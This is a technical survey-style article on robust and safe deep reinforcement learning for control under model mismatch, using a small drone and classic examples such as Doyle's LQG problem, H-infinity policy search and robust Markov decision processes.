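# Deep reinforcement learning for safety-critical control under model uncertainty

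## Why learned controllers meet systems that differ from their models

Deep reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A controller is the rule that takes measurements from a machine, such as an aircraft, a reactor or a robot, and chooses the commands to send back. Engineers have traditionally derived that rule from equations of motion. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and adjusts the rule to collect more reward. The method is called "deep" because a neural network stores the rule. Most of this training happens in a simulator, and no simulator matches the machine exactly. A good score in the simulator is therefore weak evidence of how the controller will behave on the machine, which is a serious problem in safety-critical control, where a bad command can injure people or wreck equipment.

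### A drone holding its altitude

Take a small four-rotor drone whose job is to stay 1.5 metres above the floor. Many times a second it measures its height and vertical speed, and a controller sets the total thrust of the rotors: more if the drone is low, less if it is high. This loop, from measurement to command and back through the machine to the next measurement, is feedback control. With height $z$, vertical speed $v$, thrust $F$, mass $m$ and time step $\Delta t$, the physics is roughly

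$$z_{t+1} = z_t + v_t\,\Delta t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + \left(\frac{F_t}{m} - g\right)\Delta t + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is a disturbance, an unknown input such as a gust.

Reinforcement learning describes the same loop as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states $s$ (here height and speed), a set of actions $a$ (thrust), transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to fix the odds of what comes next, with no need for the earlier history. As Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, point out, the two descriptions are equivalent, since the equations of motion and the distribution of $w_t$ together determine $P$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps states to actions,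 and the aim is the policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a policy for the Crazyflie, a 31.5-gram research drone. The policy sets a total thrust and three rotation rates fifty times a second, and a conventional onboard controller turns these into motor commands. At each step, the drone gets 4 points for staying in the air, minus 30 times the square of its distance from the target in metres and smaller penalties for speed, rotation and jerky commands. Straying more than 0.6 metres counts as a crash and incurs a 100-point penalty.

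Training starts from a network with arbitrary weights. The program lets the network fly a drone with some randomness in its actions, adjusts the weights to make actions with better-than-expected results more likely, and repeats. Researchers call these methods model-free because the adjustment formula uses only sampled flights, not the equations of motion. In this case, though, the flights came from 8,192 simulated drones flying in parallel, so the researchers still had to model the drone's mass, motor lag and thrust curve. Each minute of simulated time gives more than five days of flying across all the drones. No laboratory can match that with hardware, and early policies crash constantly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Moos et al., 2022) also gives the cost of physical trials as the reason for training in simulation. Learning from a fixed record of past flights avoids the simulator, but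 the record may hold few examples of the situations the new policy creates.

### Kinds of mismatch

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, groups the differences between simulator and robot under dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. A slightly different division is more useful for judging the claims made for a method, because a method can handle one of the kinds of difference below and fail on another.

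The simplest is a wrong parameter. Suppose that near its target the policy behaves like $F = \hat m g + k(z^* - z) - d\,v$, where $\hat m$ is the mass in the simulator, $z^*$ the target height, and $k$ and $d$ are positive constants. The real drone stops moving when $F = mg$, so it settles with an error of

$$z^* - z = \frac{(m-\hat m)\,g}{k}.$$

A drone that is heavier than its controller's model assumes settles below its target height and stays there. Feedback shrinks this error but does not remove it unless the controller also accumulates past error and acts on the sum. *AirGym* (Huang, Wang et al., 2025) measured the effect in simulation, using a fixed policy with a target height of 1.5 metres. When the hover throttle (the throttle setting that just carries the drone's weight) was wrong by 20% in one direction, the drone settled 64 centimetres too low. When it was wrong by 20% in the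 other direction, the drone settled 43 centimetres too high. Raising the drone's rotational inertia by 25% changed its height by less than a millimetre. The size of a model error therefore means very little unless the parameter is specified.

Missing dynamics are effects for which the simulator has no equation. One example is motor lag, the time a motor takes to change speed. A common model of it is $\dot\Omega = (\Omega_c - \Omega)/\tau$, where $\Omega$ is the rotor speed, $\Omega_c$ the commanded speed and $\tau$ a time constant. Saj and colleagues set $\tau$ to 30 milliseconds. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) reports a measured value of about 150 milliseconds for very small drones, and notes that simulators often assume an immediate response. If the policy makes a decision every 20 milliseconds, a motor with the 30-millisecond constant completes about half of the commanded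 change by the next decision, and one with the 150-millisecond constant about an eighth. A policy trained without lag responds to the shortfall by commanding more thrust, and overshoots. Delay also breaks the Markov property, because the drone's next state depends on earlier commands that have not yet taken full effect, as well as on its current height and speed. This is one reason why Saj and colleagues give their policy the last 32 observations rather than only the latest.

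*E2E-Fly* (2026) warns that communication delay left out of the model often causes rapid oscillation or even complete loss of control in real flight. In tests by Huang and colleagues, however, an 80-millisecond motor lag and a 20-millisecond feedback delay, tried separately, left the drone's height practically unchanged. The two findings are compatible because Huang and colleagues simulated a calm hover with one brief push, while the system in *E2E-Fly* was built for much faster flying.

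Unlike a wrong parameter, a disturbance has no correct value to look up. When Huang and colleagues flew a figure-of-eight at 1.6 metres per second outdoors in a moderate breeze, a policy trained without random forces and timing offsets succeeded in 30% of runs. A policy trained with them succeeded in 60%, which is still far from dependable.

Sensor error changes the policy's input but not the physics. Saj and colleagues add zero-mean random noise, with a typical size of one millimetre, to the simulated position. Such noise does not prepare a policy for a bias. If a drone measures its height with a downward range sensor and flies over a table 70 centimetres high, the reading drops by 70 centimetres, and a policy that relies on it climbs by the same amount.

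The last cause is change over time. A simulator that was accurate at take-off can be wrong ten minutes later, most obviously because the battery drains. Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026), in *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, found that the rotor speed of their 38-gram drone scales with voltage to the power 0.8. If thrust is proportional to the square of rotor speed, a fall from 4.2 to 3.7 volts removes about 18% of the thrust at the same motor setting, close to the error that threw Huang's simulated drone off by 64 centimetres. Flight controllers compensate by driving the motors harder as voltage falls, which works until the motors reach full power. Even with that compensation, adding a voltage reading to the policy's inputs cut the tracking error on a fast circle by 15%.

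On a real vehicle, these kinds of mismatch occur together and are hard to separate afterwards. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues built their simulator with unusual care, fitting its battery model to measurements, but it still underestimated the error on fast circles. When they replayed one policy's flights, voltage and delivered force looked about right, but the real motors reached their limits more often than the simulated ones. They list errors in state estimation, the controller's history and unmodelled turning forces as possible causes, but don't investigate further.

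### Robust, adaptive and safe

A robust policy is one fixed rule that works for every model in a stated uncertainty set, such as every drone mass between 30 and 40 grams. The designer solves $\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, P)$, choosing the policy $\pi$ with the highest score $J$ under the worst model $P$ in the set $\mathcal{U}$. An adaptive policy changes its behaviour as data come in, so it responds to the drone's current mass. *MAVEN* (2026) describes a real drone that flew the same course three times without landing while experimenters stuck magnets to it between runs. One policy handled all three runs by inferring the change from recent motion. A safe policy keeps the system within stated limits, such as a minimum height of half a metre.

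None of these properties guarantees the others. A drone that never takes off violates no altitude limit but does nothing useful. A robust policy can perform very well in the worst case and still occasionally fly below the minimum altitude. Adaptation takes time, during which the system may fail, and it relies on a model that can also be wrong. The network that Saj and colleagues trained to estimate outside forces predicted a steady force on the real drone even in undisturbed flight, because of uneven weight, worn motors, the battery and air effects near the ground. They corrected the estimate with data from three short flights.

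Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found four meanings of "safe" in the literature: consistent performance, respect for constraints, a correctly specified objective, and openness to human intervention. The second is the relevant one here, and it is what control engineers normally mean by the word.

Maximising expected reward gives none of the three properties. It does not ensure robustness, because the expectation $J(\pi,P)$ measures performance only under the simulator's $P$. Domain randomisation, which trains one policy across simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters, includes more models in the average but still optimises an average. Maximising expected reward does not ensure adaptation either. When the state is complete and $P$ never changes, some fixed function of the current state is optimal, so learning to detect a change in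 $P$ earns no extra reward.

The reward used by Saj and colleagues trades safety against precision. With training flights of up to 250 decisions and a discount of 0.99, a perfect hover scores about 368 and an immediate crash scores −100. A policy that hovers perfectly but crashes at the start of one flight in a thousand therefore loses about 0.47 points on average, the same as a policy that never crashes but hovers 1.3 centimetres off target. A policy that never crashes but hovers less precisely than that ranks below the one that crashes. Raising the crash penalty changes how much precision offsets a crash, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

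### Two classifications from the early 2020s

The survey by Moos and colleagues sorts robust methods by what an imagined adversary may alter during training. The idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that limits the effect of the worst disturbance.

| Class | What the adversary controls | On the drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transition robust | The transition probabilities, within an uncertainty set | Picks the mass, anywhere from 30 to 40 grams |
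| Disturbance robust | An outside force | Pushes down at the worst moment |
| Action robust | Part of the command | Replaces a tenth of every thrust command |
| Observation robust | The measurement that reaches the policy | Shifts the height reading by up to 5 centimetres |

The classes overlap more than the table suggests. In all four, the machine appears not to respond to the policy's actions as expected. The survey notes that researchers have used false observations to train policies to cope with wrong physical parameters, although no theory connected the two. Most of the convergence proofs concerned the first class, and mainly covered problems with a small, finite set of states, which excludes drones. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), from the same year, divided the problems differently. It had no separate class for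 outside forces, grouped uncertain rewards with uncertain transitions, and treated generalisation to new environments as a separate subject.

The other classification is by how firmly a method enforces limits. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write a limit as a function $c$ that must not exceed zero. For example, a minimum height of half a metre gives $c = 0.5 - z$, where $z$ is the height. They define three levels of enforcement.

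- Level III, guaranteed: $c \le 0$ at every time step, whatever the allowed disturbance.
- Level II, probabilistic: $\Pr(c \le 0) \ge p$ at every time step.
- Level I, encouraged: violations carry a penalty, or their expected total over a run stays below a budget.

The middle level is weaker than it sounds, because at fifty steps a second, $p = 0.999$ per step permits an average of three violating steps a minute. At Level I, the budget limits only the average across flights, so a method can provably keep it even if one flight among many is disastrous.

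Newer surveys organise the field differently from these two. The 2026 tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues (Schoellig also co-wrote the Brunke survey) classifies methods by what they learn from data, how they measure the error in what they have learned, and which guarantee that error measure supports. It lists the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic". Such policies have guarantees only when something is added, for example a safety filter, which corrects a policy's action when it could lead to a violation. The tutorial also stresses that a system within its limits now may already be unable to avoid violating them. For example, the rotors in Saj's model can produce a combined thrust of at most 0.59 newtons, against a weight of 0.31 newtons, so a drone descending at 2 metres per second needs at least 22 centimetres to stop. If it is at 60 centimetres and the minimum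 allowed height is 50, it is still within its limits but cannot stop in time.

### The form of a guarantee

Every guarantee in this field depends on assumptions. A deterministic guarantee ensures that a property always holds, provided the disturbance stays inside a known bounded set. A probabilistic guarantee ensures that the property holds with a stated probability or on average, provided the disturbance is distributed in an assumed way. Assumptions about the distribution are often harder to meet, even though they can seem less demanding. For example, the standard definition of stochastic stability given by Schoellig and colleagues assumes that disturbances average zero and are independent from one step to the next. A two-second gust violates the independence assumption because, at 50 steps per second, it pushes in the same direction for a hundred steps.

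Brunke and colleagues state that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. The braking drone is an example. If its rotors deliver 0.59 newtons and respond at once, and its height reading is exact, then a drone descending at 2 metres per second that brakes fully at 75 centimetres provably never drops below its 50-centimetre floor. It falls to 37 centimetres with a fifth less thrust, and to about 47 with full thrust but a 30-millisecond motor lag. Neither result contradicts the proof, because each case breaks one of its assumptions.

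Each method's proof depends on a condition but does not specify who checks that it holds. An engineer may check it by measuring thrust on a test stand, a monitor may compare predicted with actual motion during flight, or a regulator may ask to see the evidence, but it is also possible that nobody checks.

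## What robust control theory says about controllers found by maximising reward

Robust control theory measures how far a real machine may depart from its model before the control loop becomes unstable, meaning that some deviation from the target grows instead of dying out. The most precise results concern linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the command and the disturbance. A drone's motion is close to linear near hover but not during a flip. Deep policies are also nonlinear, but linear problems make a good test for reinforcement learning because their exact solutions are known.

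### Margins and the small-gain condition

Suppose an actuator delivers $k$ times its modelled effect. The gain margin is the range of $k$ around 1 for which the loop stays stable. With a range of 0.5 to 2, for example, the loop stays stable if the actuator is between half and twice as strong as modelled.

The phase margin is the largest shift in an oscillation's timing, measured as an angle, that the loop tolerates at frequencies where one trip around the loop leaves a signal's size unchanged. A delay of $\tau$ seconds shifts an oscillation of $\omega$ radians per second by $\omega\tau$ radians, so a 20-millisecond delay shifts a 10-radian-per-second oscillation by about 11 degrees. Since gain and timing usually change together, engineers also use the disk margin. A disk margin of $m$ means the loop tolerates every combination of gain and phase change inside a disk in the complex plane that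 crosses the real axis at $1/m$ and $m$, so a margin of 1 means no tolerance.

Most real mismatch is more complicated than a constant factor. Motor lag, for instance, weakens and delays fast commands but barely affects slow ones. The H-infinity norm gives such an effect a single size:

$$\|T\|_\infty = \sup_{\omega}\; \sigma_{\max}\!\left(T(e^{j\omega})\right).$$

Here $T(e^{j\omega})$ is the response of a stable system $T$ to an oscillation at frequency $\omega$, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest amplification over all combinations of inputs. The norm is therefore the most by which the system can amplify any input. Cui, Başar and Jiang (2023), in *A Reinforcement Learning Look at Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, use it to state the small-gain condition. Let $\Delta$ be the mismatch, and let $T$ be the rest of the loop as the mismatch meets it. Then

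$$\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \frac{1}{\gamma} \quad\text{and}\quad \|T\|_\infty < \gamma \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{the loop is stable.}$$

A signal that shrinks on every trip around the loop cannot build up. If $\gamma = 5$, the loop stays stable with any stable mismatch that passes on at most a fifth of the signal it receives. The engineer needs to know only the size of the mismatch, not its form. The condition is cautious because it assumes the worst possible timing at every frequency, and the actual mismatch may be much less harmful.

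### H-infinity control as a game

H-infinity control looks for a controller that keeps this norm low. One way to write the problem is as a game between the command $u$ and the disturbance $w$:

$$\min_{u}\;\sup_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \left(x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R_u u_t - w_t^\top R_w w_t\right)\right].$$

The first term penalises deviation from the target, the second penalises control effort, and the third subtracts a penalty for the size of the disturbance. If $R_w = \gamma^2 I$, the system starts at rest, and the controller can keep the total at or below zero for every disturbance, then the weighted deviations are never more than $\gamma$ times as large as the disturbance that caused them. This is equivalent to an H-infinity norm of at most $\gamma$. Lowering $\gamma$ reduces the penalty on disturbances, and below some minimum $\gamma$ no controller can keep the total at or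 below zero for all of them.

When the controller measures the full state, the controller and the disturbance each have a best strategy that is linear in the state, $u = -Kx$ and $w = -Lx$, with fixed matrices $K$ and $L$. Zhang, Hu and Başar note in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the resulting controller also withstands nonlinear disturbances, so $w$ can represent the error from approximating a nonlinear system with a linear model. Robust Markov decision processes involve a similar contest over transition probabilities.

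### Doyle's example

In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle published a small problem in which the controller with the best average cost has almost no margin. The system is

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

Without control, both states grow exponentially. The controller receives only $y$, a noisy measurement of $x_1$. Problems with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise are called LQG (linear quadratic Gaussian) problems, and their optimal controller has a known form. An estimator runs a copy of the model alongside the real system and corrects the copy's state with each measurement. A fixed gain then turns the estimated state into a command.

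Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, re-ran the example with ten decisions a second. They set the cost at each step to $1000\,(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$ and gave the disturbance $w$ a variance of 1,000 and the sensor noise $v$ a variance of 1. They computed the optimal controller, then searched for a policy by gradient ascent on the reward, the negative of the cost.

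| | Optimal controller | Policy from gradient search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost | 137,300 | 148,800 |
| Tolerated gain | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |
| Phase margin | ±0.070 degrees | ±0.331 degrees |
| Disk margin | 1.0007 | 1.009 |

With the optimal controller, the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is 0.07% stronger or 2% weaker than modelled. For comparison, the battery drain described earlier reduced a small drone's thrust by about 18%. The small-gain condition implies that a loop this sensitive to gain error must amplify some signals at the actuator by a factor of more than a thousand.

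The learned policy is 8.3% worse than the optimum on the control objective and tolerates a slightly larger gain increase, but an increase of 1.1% still destabilises it. The reward did not reflect this fragility because the search evaluated every policy on the exact model.

The policy in this experiment was very small, a linear filter with two internal states and four adjustable parameters. The search began from 30,000 random starting points and took 100 gradient steps from each. Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the reward and its gradient exactly from the system's equations, whereas deep reinforcement learning estimates them from noisy trial runs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often deep networks end up with margins this small.

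LQG is a special case of reinforcement learning with incomplete measurements, and optimal LQG controllers can have arbitrarily small stability margins. There can therefore be no general proof that maximising expected reward produces a useful margin. More capable training does not help, because a deep network that matched the optimal LQG controller's behaviour would have the same margins.

A suboptimal policy may or may not be more robust than the optimal one. In a second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, the policy had too few parameters to represent the optimal controller. Over 25 searches, the resulting policies had costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, compared with an optimum of 0.0072, and disk margins between 1.0131 and 1.31. So policies with similar rewards tolerated gain increases ranging from about 1% to about 31%.

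### Perturbing the input during training

Two obvious remedies, training with stronger random disturbances and penalising deviations from the target more heavily, shrink the stability margins in Doyle's example. Training with random disturbances does not prepare a policy for actuator errors. The disturbances do not depend on what the policy does, whereas an actuator error multiplies the policy's commands, so its effect feeds back through the loop.

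Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the command by $1+\delta$ before it reached the simulated system, drawing $\delta$ uniformly between $-b$ and $b$ for each round of data collection. They tried values of $b$ from 0 to 0.4, running 20 searches per value on Doyle's example and 25 on the aircraft. In both cases a larger $b$ brought a larger disk margin and a higher cost, so adjusting $b$ trades performance against robustness. The method needs no model of the system and suits hardware experiments as well as simulation.

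They offer no theory for why it works, but a plausible reason is that an unstable loop has infinite average cost over an unlimited run. If the policy is unstable for any appreciable share of the sampled $\delta$, its expected cost is also infinite, and the search must move away from it. This argument is weaker when training runs are short, because a slowly growing deviation may add little cost before the run ends.

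### What full measurements change

When the controller measures every state exactly, the optimal controller is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). In continuous time with a single input, the LQR is guaranteed a gain margin from one half to infinity and a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. Doyle's example showed that these guarantees no longer hold once the controller has to estimate part of the state.

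Digital controllers, which act at fixed intervals, can be sensitive to model error even with perfect measurements. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) studies a discrete-time relative of Doyle's system, where $\sigma$ sets the penalty on control effort. With full measurements, the optimal regulator tolerates a gain increase of less than $2\sqrt\sigma$. This is under 2% at $\sigma = 0.0001$ and vanishes as $\sigma$ goes to zero. The low penalty leads to very aggressive control, which leaves a deviation that barely shrinks from one step to the next, so a small model error is enough to make it grow.

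The same fragility makes these systems expensive to learn. For $N$ recorded runs, Lee and colleagues proved that the excess cost over the optimum is at least

$$\frac{1}{4N}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(H\, I^{-1}\right),$$

where $H$ measures how sharply the cost rises when the controller is designed for slightly wrong parameters, and $I$ measures how much one run reveals about those parameters. The bound applies once $N$ is large enough, and it concerns the worst case among systems close to the one in question. In the partially measured version of their example, where $\sigma$ is also the variance of the sensor noise, the bound grows as $\sigma^{-3/2}/N$. Reducing $\sigma$ a hundredfold therefore multiplies the data needed by a thousand, although the optimal cost itself settles to a constant. A better sensor makes the learning problem harder, which is not what most people would guess.

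The bound covers every algorithm that turns the data into a stabilising linear controller. Giving the policy a stack of past observations, as Saj and colleagues did with their drone, does not avoid it. A stable variant of the system shows the same growth, so instability of the uncontrolled system is not the cause. Lee and colleagues call the example contrived, but they expect similar trouble in any system that responds strongly in some directions and weakly in others. More data also cannot correct a model with the wrong structure. If the learner holds one actuator coefficient at a value that is off by $\varepsilon$, the excess cost scales with $\varepsilon^2 H$ however many runs it records.

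### When gradient search preserves robustness

A policy-gradient method changes the controller a little at a time in the direction that raises the estimated reward. If the training happens on a real machine, every intermediate controller has to be safe to run, not just the last one.

The LQR cost rises to infinity as the controller approaches the edge of the stabilising set, so any method that keeps lowering the cost in small enough steps stays inside the set. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for $\mathcal{H}_2$ Linear Control with $\mathcal{H}_\infty$ Robustness Guarantee*, showed that this guarantee fails when the controller must also keep its H-infinity norm below a limit. The cost stays finite at the edge of the permitted set, so a step that lowers the cost can cross the edge.

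Zhang and colleagues analysed three update rules and proved that two of them never cross the limit. The natural policy gradient rescales the gradient according to the states the system visits, and the Gauss–Newton method also takes account of curvature. Both converge to the best controller within the limit. Zhang and colleagues call this implicit regularisation, because the controller stays within the limit without the constraint being programmed into the algorithm. This effect depends on the choice of algorithm, whereas the stability of LQR search holds for any descent method with suitable steps.

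That proof assumes a known model and allows the controller to come arbitrarily close to the limit, so an error in an estimated gradient could push it past. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves both problems for tasks of fixed length with full measurements. Its method estimates gradients from a finite number of sampled runs and provably keeps a set level of robustness throughout training.

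They also proved that the H-infinity game has the same solution as a problem with no opponent in it, called risk-sensitive control. Cui and colleagues write its cost, for outputs $y_t$ that combine deviation and effort, as

$$\lim_{\tau\to\infty}\frac{2\gamma^2}{\tau}\,\log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{1}{2\gamma^2}\sum_{t=0}^{\tau} y_t^\top y_t\right)\right].$$

The exponential makes a few very bad runs count for more than many slightly bad ones. For linear systems, a designer can therefore make a controller robust by changing what the learner minimises, and the theory gives the exact change.

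Cui and colleagues also proved that the search still leads to a controller near the best one when every update contains a sufficiently small error. In a simulated three-state system with a norm limit of 5, they added an error of size 0.1 to each update, and the norm stayed below the limit for the whole search.

All of these robust control methods need a starting controller that already meets the robustness condition. Most also assume full measurements, whereas Doyle's example has incomplete ones. *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth $H_\infty$ Output-Feedback Policy Search* (Soleymani and Jaillet, 2026) addresses incomplete measurements. Earlier work had shown that, under a technical condition, a point where the H-infinity cost is exactly flat is globally optimal, but algorithms cannot in general reach such a point in finite time. Soleymani and Jaillet proved that, within a bounded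 region where the condition holds, a point with slope $\varepsilon$ has a cost at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ above the optimum. They acknowledge that classical methods already solve this problem when the model is known. The result matters for methods that search over policies directly, possibly using data.

### When adversarial training destabilises the loop

A popular way to make deep policies robust is to train them in alternation with an adversary that applies disturbances. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea, in their 2020 paper, on a system with one state:

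$$x_{t+1} = 2.7\,x_t - 0.45\,u_t - 0.15\,w_t, \qquad \text{cost} = x_t^2 + u_t^2 - 2.0736\,w_t^2.$$

With $u = -Kx$ and $w = -Lx$, each step multiplies the state by $2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L$. The loop is stable if this factor is between −1 and 1. The gradients were exact, so sampling noise cannot have caused the failure.

They started from $K = -4.6$ with no adversary, where the multiplier is 0.63 and the loop is comfortably stable. They then trained the adversary while keeping the policy fixed, and $L$ rose until the loop became unstable. The multiplier reaches 1 at $L \approx 2.47$. At that point the adversary's penalty for its disturbance is about $12.6\,x^2$ per step, while the cost it inflicts is $22.2\,x^2$, so it always gains by making $x$ larger. Its score therefore has no upper limit, and following the gradient takes $L$ out of the stable region.

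The H-infinity norm identifies this bad starting point in advance. With the weights in this cost, a controller is robustly stable if its norm is below 1. The norm is about 1.33 for $K=-4.6$ and about 0.95 for $K=-6.6$. Starting from $K=-6.6$, the adversary settles at $L=-2.56$ with the loop still stable. But when the policy then trained against that fixed adversary, it too ran into the unstable region. The adversary's penalty, now $13.6\,x^2$ per step, is subtracted from the policy's cost. Once $K$ rises above about −3.55, the penalty is larger than the policy's own cost terms, so the policy improves its score by letting the state grow.

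Zhang and colleagues proved that a different schedule avoids both failures. The adversary trains to convergence, the policy takes a single natural-gradient step of limited size, and the cycle repeats. If the initial policy is robustly stable, every later policy is too, and the sequence converges to the solution of the game. If the initial controller isn't robustly stable, they first adjust it to lower its H-infinity norm below 1, which requires a way to compute or estimate the norm. After this adjustment, even simple alternating updates converged on the one-state system. Some other schedules failed in their simulations even from a robustly stable start.

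### From linear systems to neural policies

Near one operating point, such as hover, a smooth neural policy behaves almost like a linear controller, so an engineer can use the linear tools to calculate its margins. Those margins apply only to small deviations. The small-gain condition extends to nonlinear systems, provided there is a bound on how much the network can magnify a change in its input (its Lipschitz constant). For an ordinary network, meeting the condition usually requires a bound so tight that the policy can do little.

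In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) lessen this drawback by changing the network's input. Their design starts with a conventional stabilising controller and an observer, which uses a model of the system to predict each measurement. The network receives the difference between measurement and prediction, which they call the surprise, and adds a correction to the controller's command. If the system is linear and the model is exact, the corrections don't affect the surprises, because the observer already accounts for them. The network then creates no new feedback loop, so any stable network keeps the whole system stable, whatever reward it is trained on.

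They trained such structured policies on Doyle's example, in runs lasting 100 seconds, and compared them with networks that added corrections based on the raw measurements. Partly and fully trained versions of the raw-measurement policy looked stable for the 100 seconds and had a lower control cost than the conventional controller alone, but they went unstable in longer test runs. The structured policies remained stable at every stage of training and came close to the optimal cost. This is better evidence about neural networks than the four-parameter search, and it shows that a controller can score well over a finite run even when the loop is unstable.

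When the model is wrong, the network's corrections affect its prediction errors, and stability again depends on a small-gain bound. Barbara and colleagues tested this on a linearised model of a cart balancing a pole, with pole masses from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms. The bounded network stayed stable over the whole range and performed close to optimally. A standard recurrent network added to the same conventional controller became unstable for light poles, even though it had trained on masses sampled from the full range.

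The guarantee weakens when the system is nonlinear, the measurements are incomplete and disturbances are present. The proof then shows that the disturbed path stays within a bounded tube around the undisturbed one, but it no longer guarantees that two runs with the same inputs will converge if they start from different states. Cao and Furieri (2025), in *Distributed Control of Network Systems in the Space of Stabilizing Graph Neural Network Policies*, use a related structure for many interconnected systems and prove that it tolerates perturbations in both the model's parameters and the pattern of connections.

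In these newer designs, the guarantees depend on the parts around the network rather than on the network itself. Barbara and colleagues need a good observer, which requires a good model. If the model is uncertain, they also need a limit on how strongly the network's corrections feed back into the surprises. They could calculate that limit for the linearised cart across the range of masses, but they leave finding tight limits for complex systems such as robots to future work.

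## Proofs about planning against the worst model in a set

The theory of robust Markov decision processes does not rely on linearity, unlike the margins and small-gain bounds of robust control. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and it allows the probabilities of moving between states to be wrong in almost any way. As in H-infinity control, the designer plans for the worst an adversary can do, but this adversary picks the transition probabilities from an uncertainty set.

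Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed the theory in parallel. Both started from a weakness in the standard practice of estimating transition probabilities from limited records and then computing the best policy as if the estimates were exact. That policy can be very sensitive to errors in those estimates.

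### One decision, two actions

Suppose a failure deducts 100 points, action A earns 10 points, and action B earns 4. By the best estimate, A fails with probability 0.05 and B with probability 0.01. The data are also compatible with probabilities from 0.02 to 0.10 for A and from 0.005 to 0.02 for B.

| | Nominal value | Worst value in the set | Best value in the set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action A | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
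| Action B | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 |

A designer who trusts the estimates picks A, while one who plans against the worst model picks B. Compared with A, B is 2 points worse if the estimates are right and 2 points better if both actions are as bad as the data allow. The robust choice depends only on the upper end of each range.

B is guaranteed to earn at least 2 on average if its true failure rate is at most 0.02. If the true rate is 0.10, B's value is 4 − 10 = −6, so the guarantee fails, and no one could tell this from the calculation. Even when the guarantee holds, B may still fail once in fifty uses, because the guarantee covers only the average.

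### The robust Bellman equation

When decisions follow one another, the designer needs the value $V(s)$ of each state, meaning the best total discounted reward obtainable from there. The ordinary Bellman equation sets this equal to the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. The robust version inserts a minimum:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \right].$$

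Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of next-state distributions that the adversary may use after action $a$ in state $s$. Robust value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess, computing the right-hand side for every state, using the results as the next guess, and repeating.

Iyengar's proof that this converges is short. Take two guesses, $U$ and $V$, that differ by at most $d$ in any state. Under any one distribution $p$ their averages also differ by at most $d$, because probabilities add up to 1. Taking the minimum over $p$ and then the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap, and the discount shrinks it. Writing $L$ for one round of the calculation,

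$$\|LU - LV\| \le \gamma\,\|U - V\|,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest difference over all states. At $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 rounds cut the error a hundredfold, the same guaranteed rate as without an adversary. Iyengar also proved that the designer loses nothing by using a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. A duality theorem by Nilim and El Ghaoui, which Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, restate, adds that the order of play makes no difference. A designer who commits to a policy first does as well as one who sees the adversary's model before choosing.

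### Building the set from data

Suppose an engineer has recorded $n$ trials of one action in one state, and let $\hat p$ be the observed frequencies of the next states. Iyengar's set contains every distribution $p$ that is close enough to $\hat p$ in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D(p\,\|\,\hat p) = \sum_{s'} p(s') \ln\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')} \;\le\; \frac{q_{S-1}(\omega)}{2n}.$$

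Here $S$ is the number of states, $\omega$ is the desired confidence and $q_{S-1}(\omega)$ is the $\omega$-quantile of the chi-square distribution with $S-1$ degrees of freedom. For large $n$, the set contains the true distribution with probability close to $\omega$.

The upper ends in the two-action example could have come from this formula. With 5 failures in 100 trials of A, the upper end of the 95% set is 0.098, and with 5 failures in 500 trials of B, it is 0.020. If A had failed 15 times in 300 trials, its upper end would be 0.077 and its worst value about 2.3, so the robust designer would switch back to A. This kind of caution comes from a lack of data, so it decreases as data accumulate.

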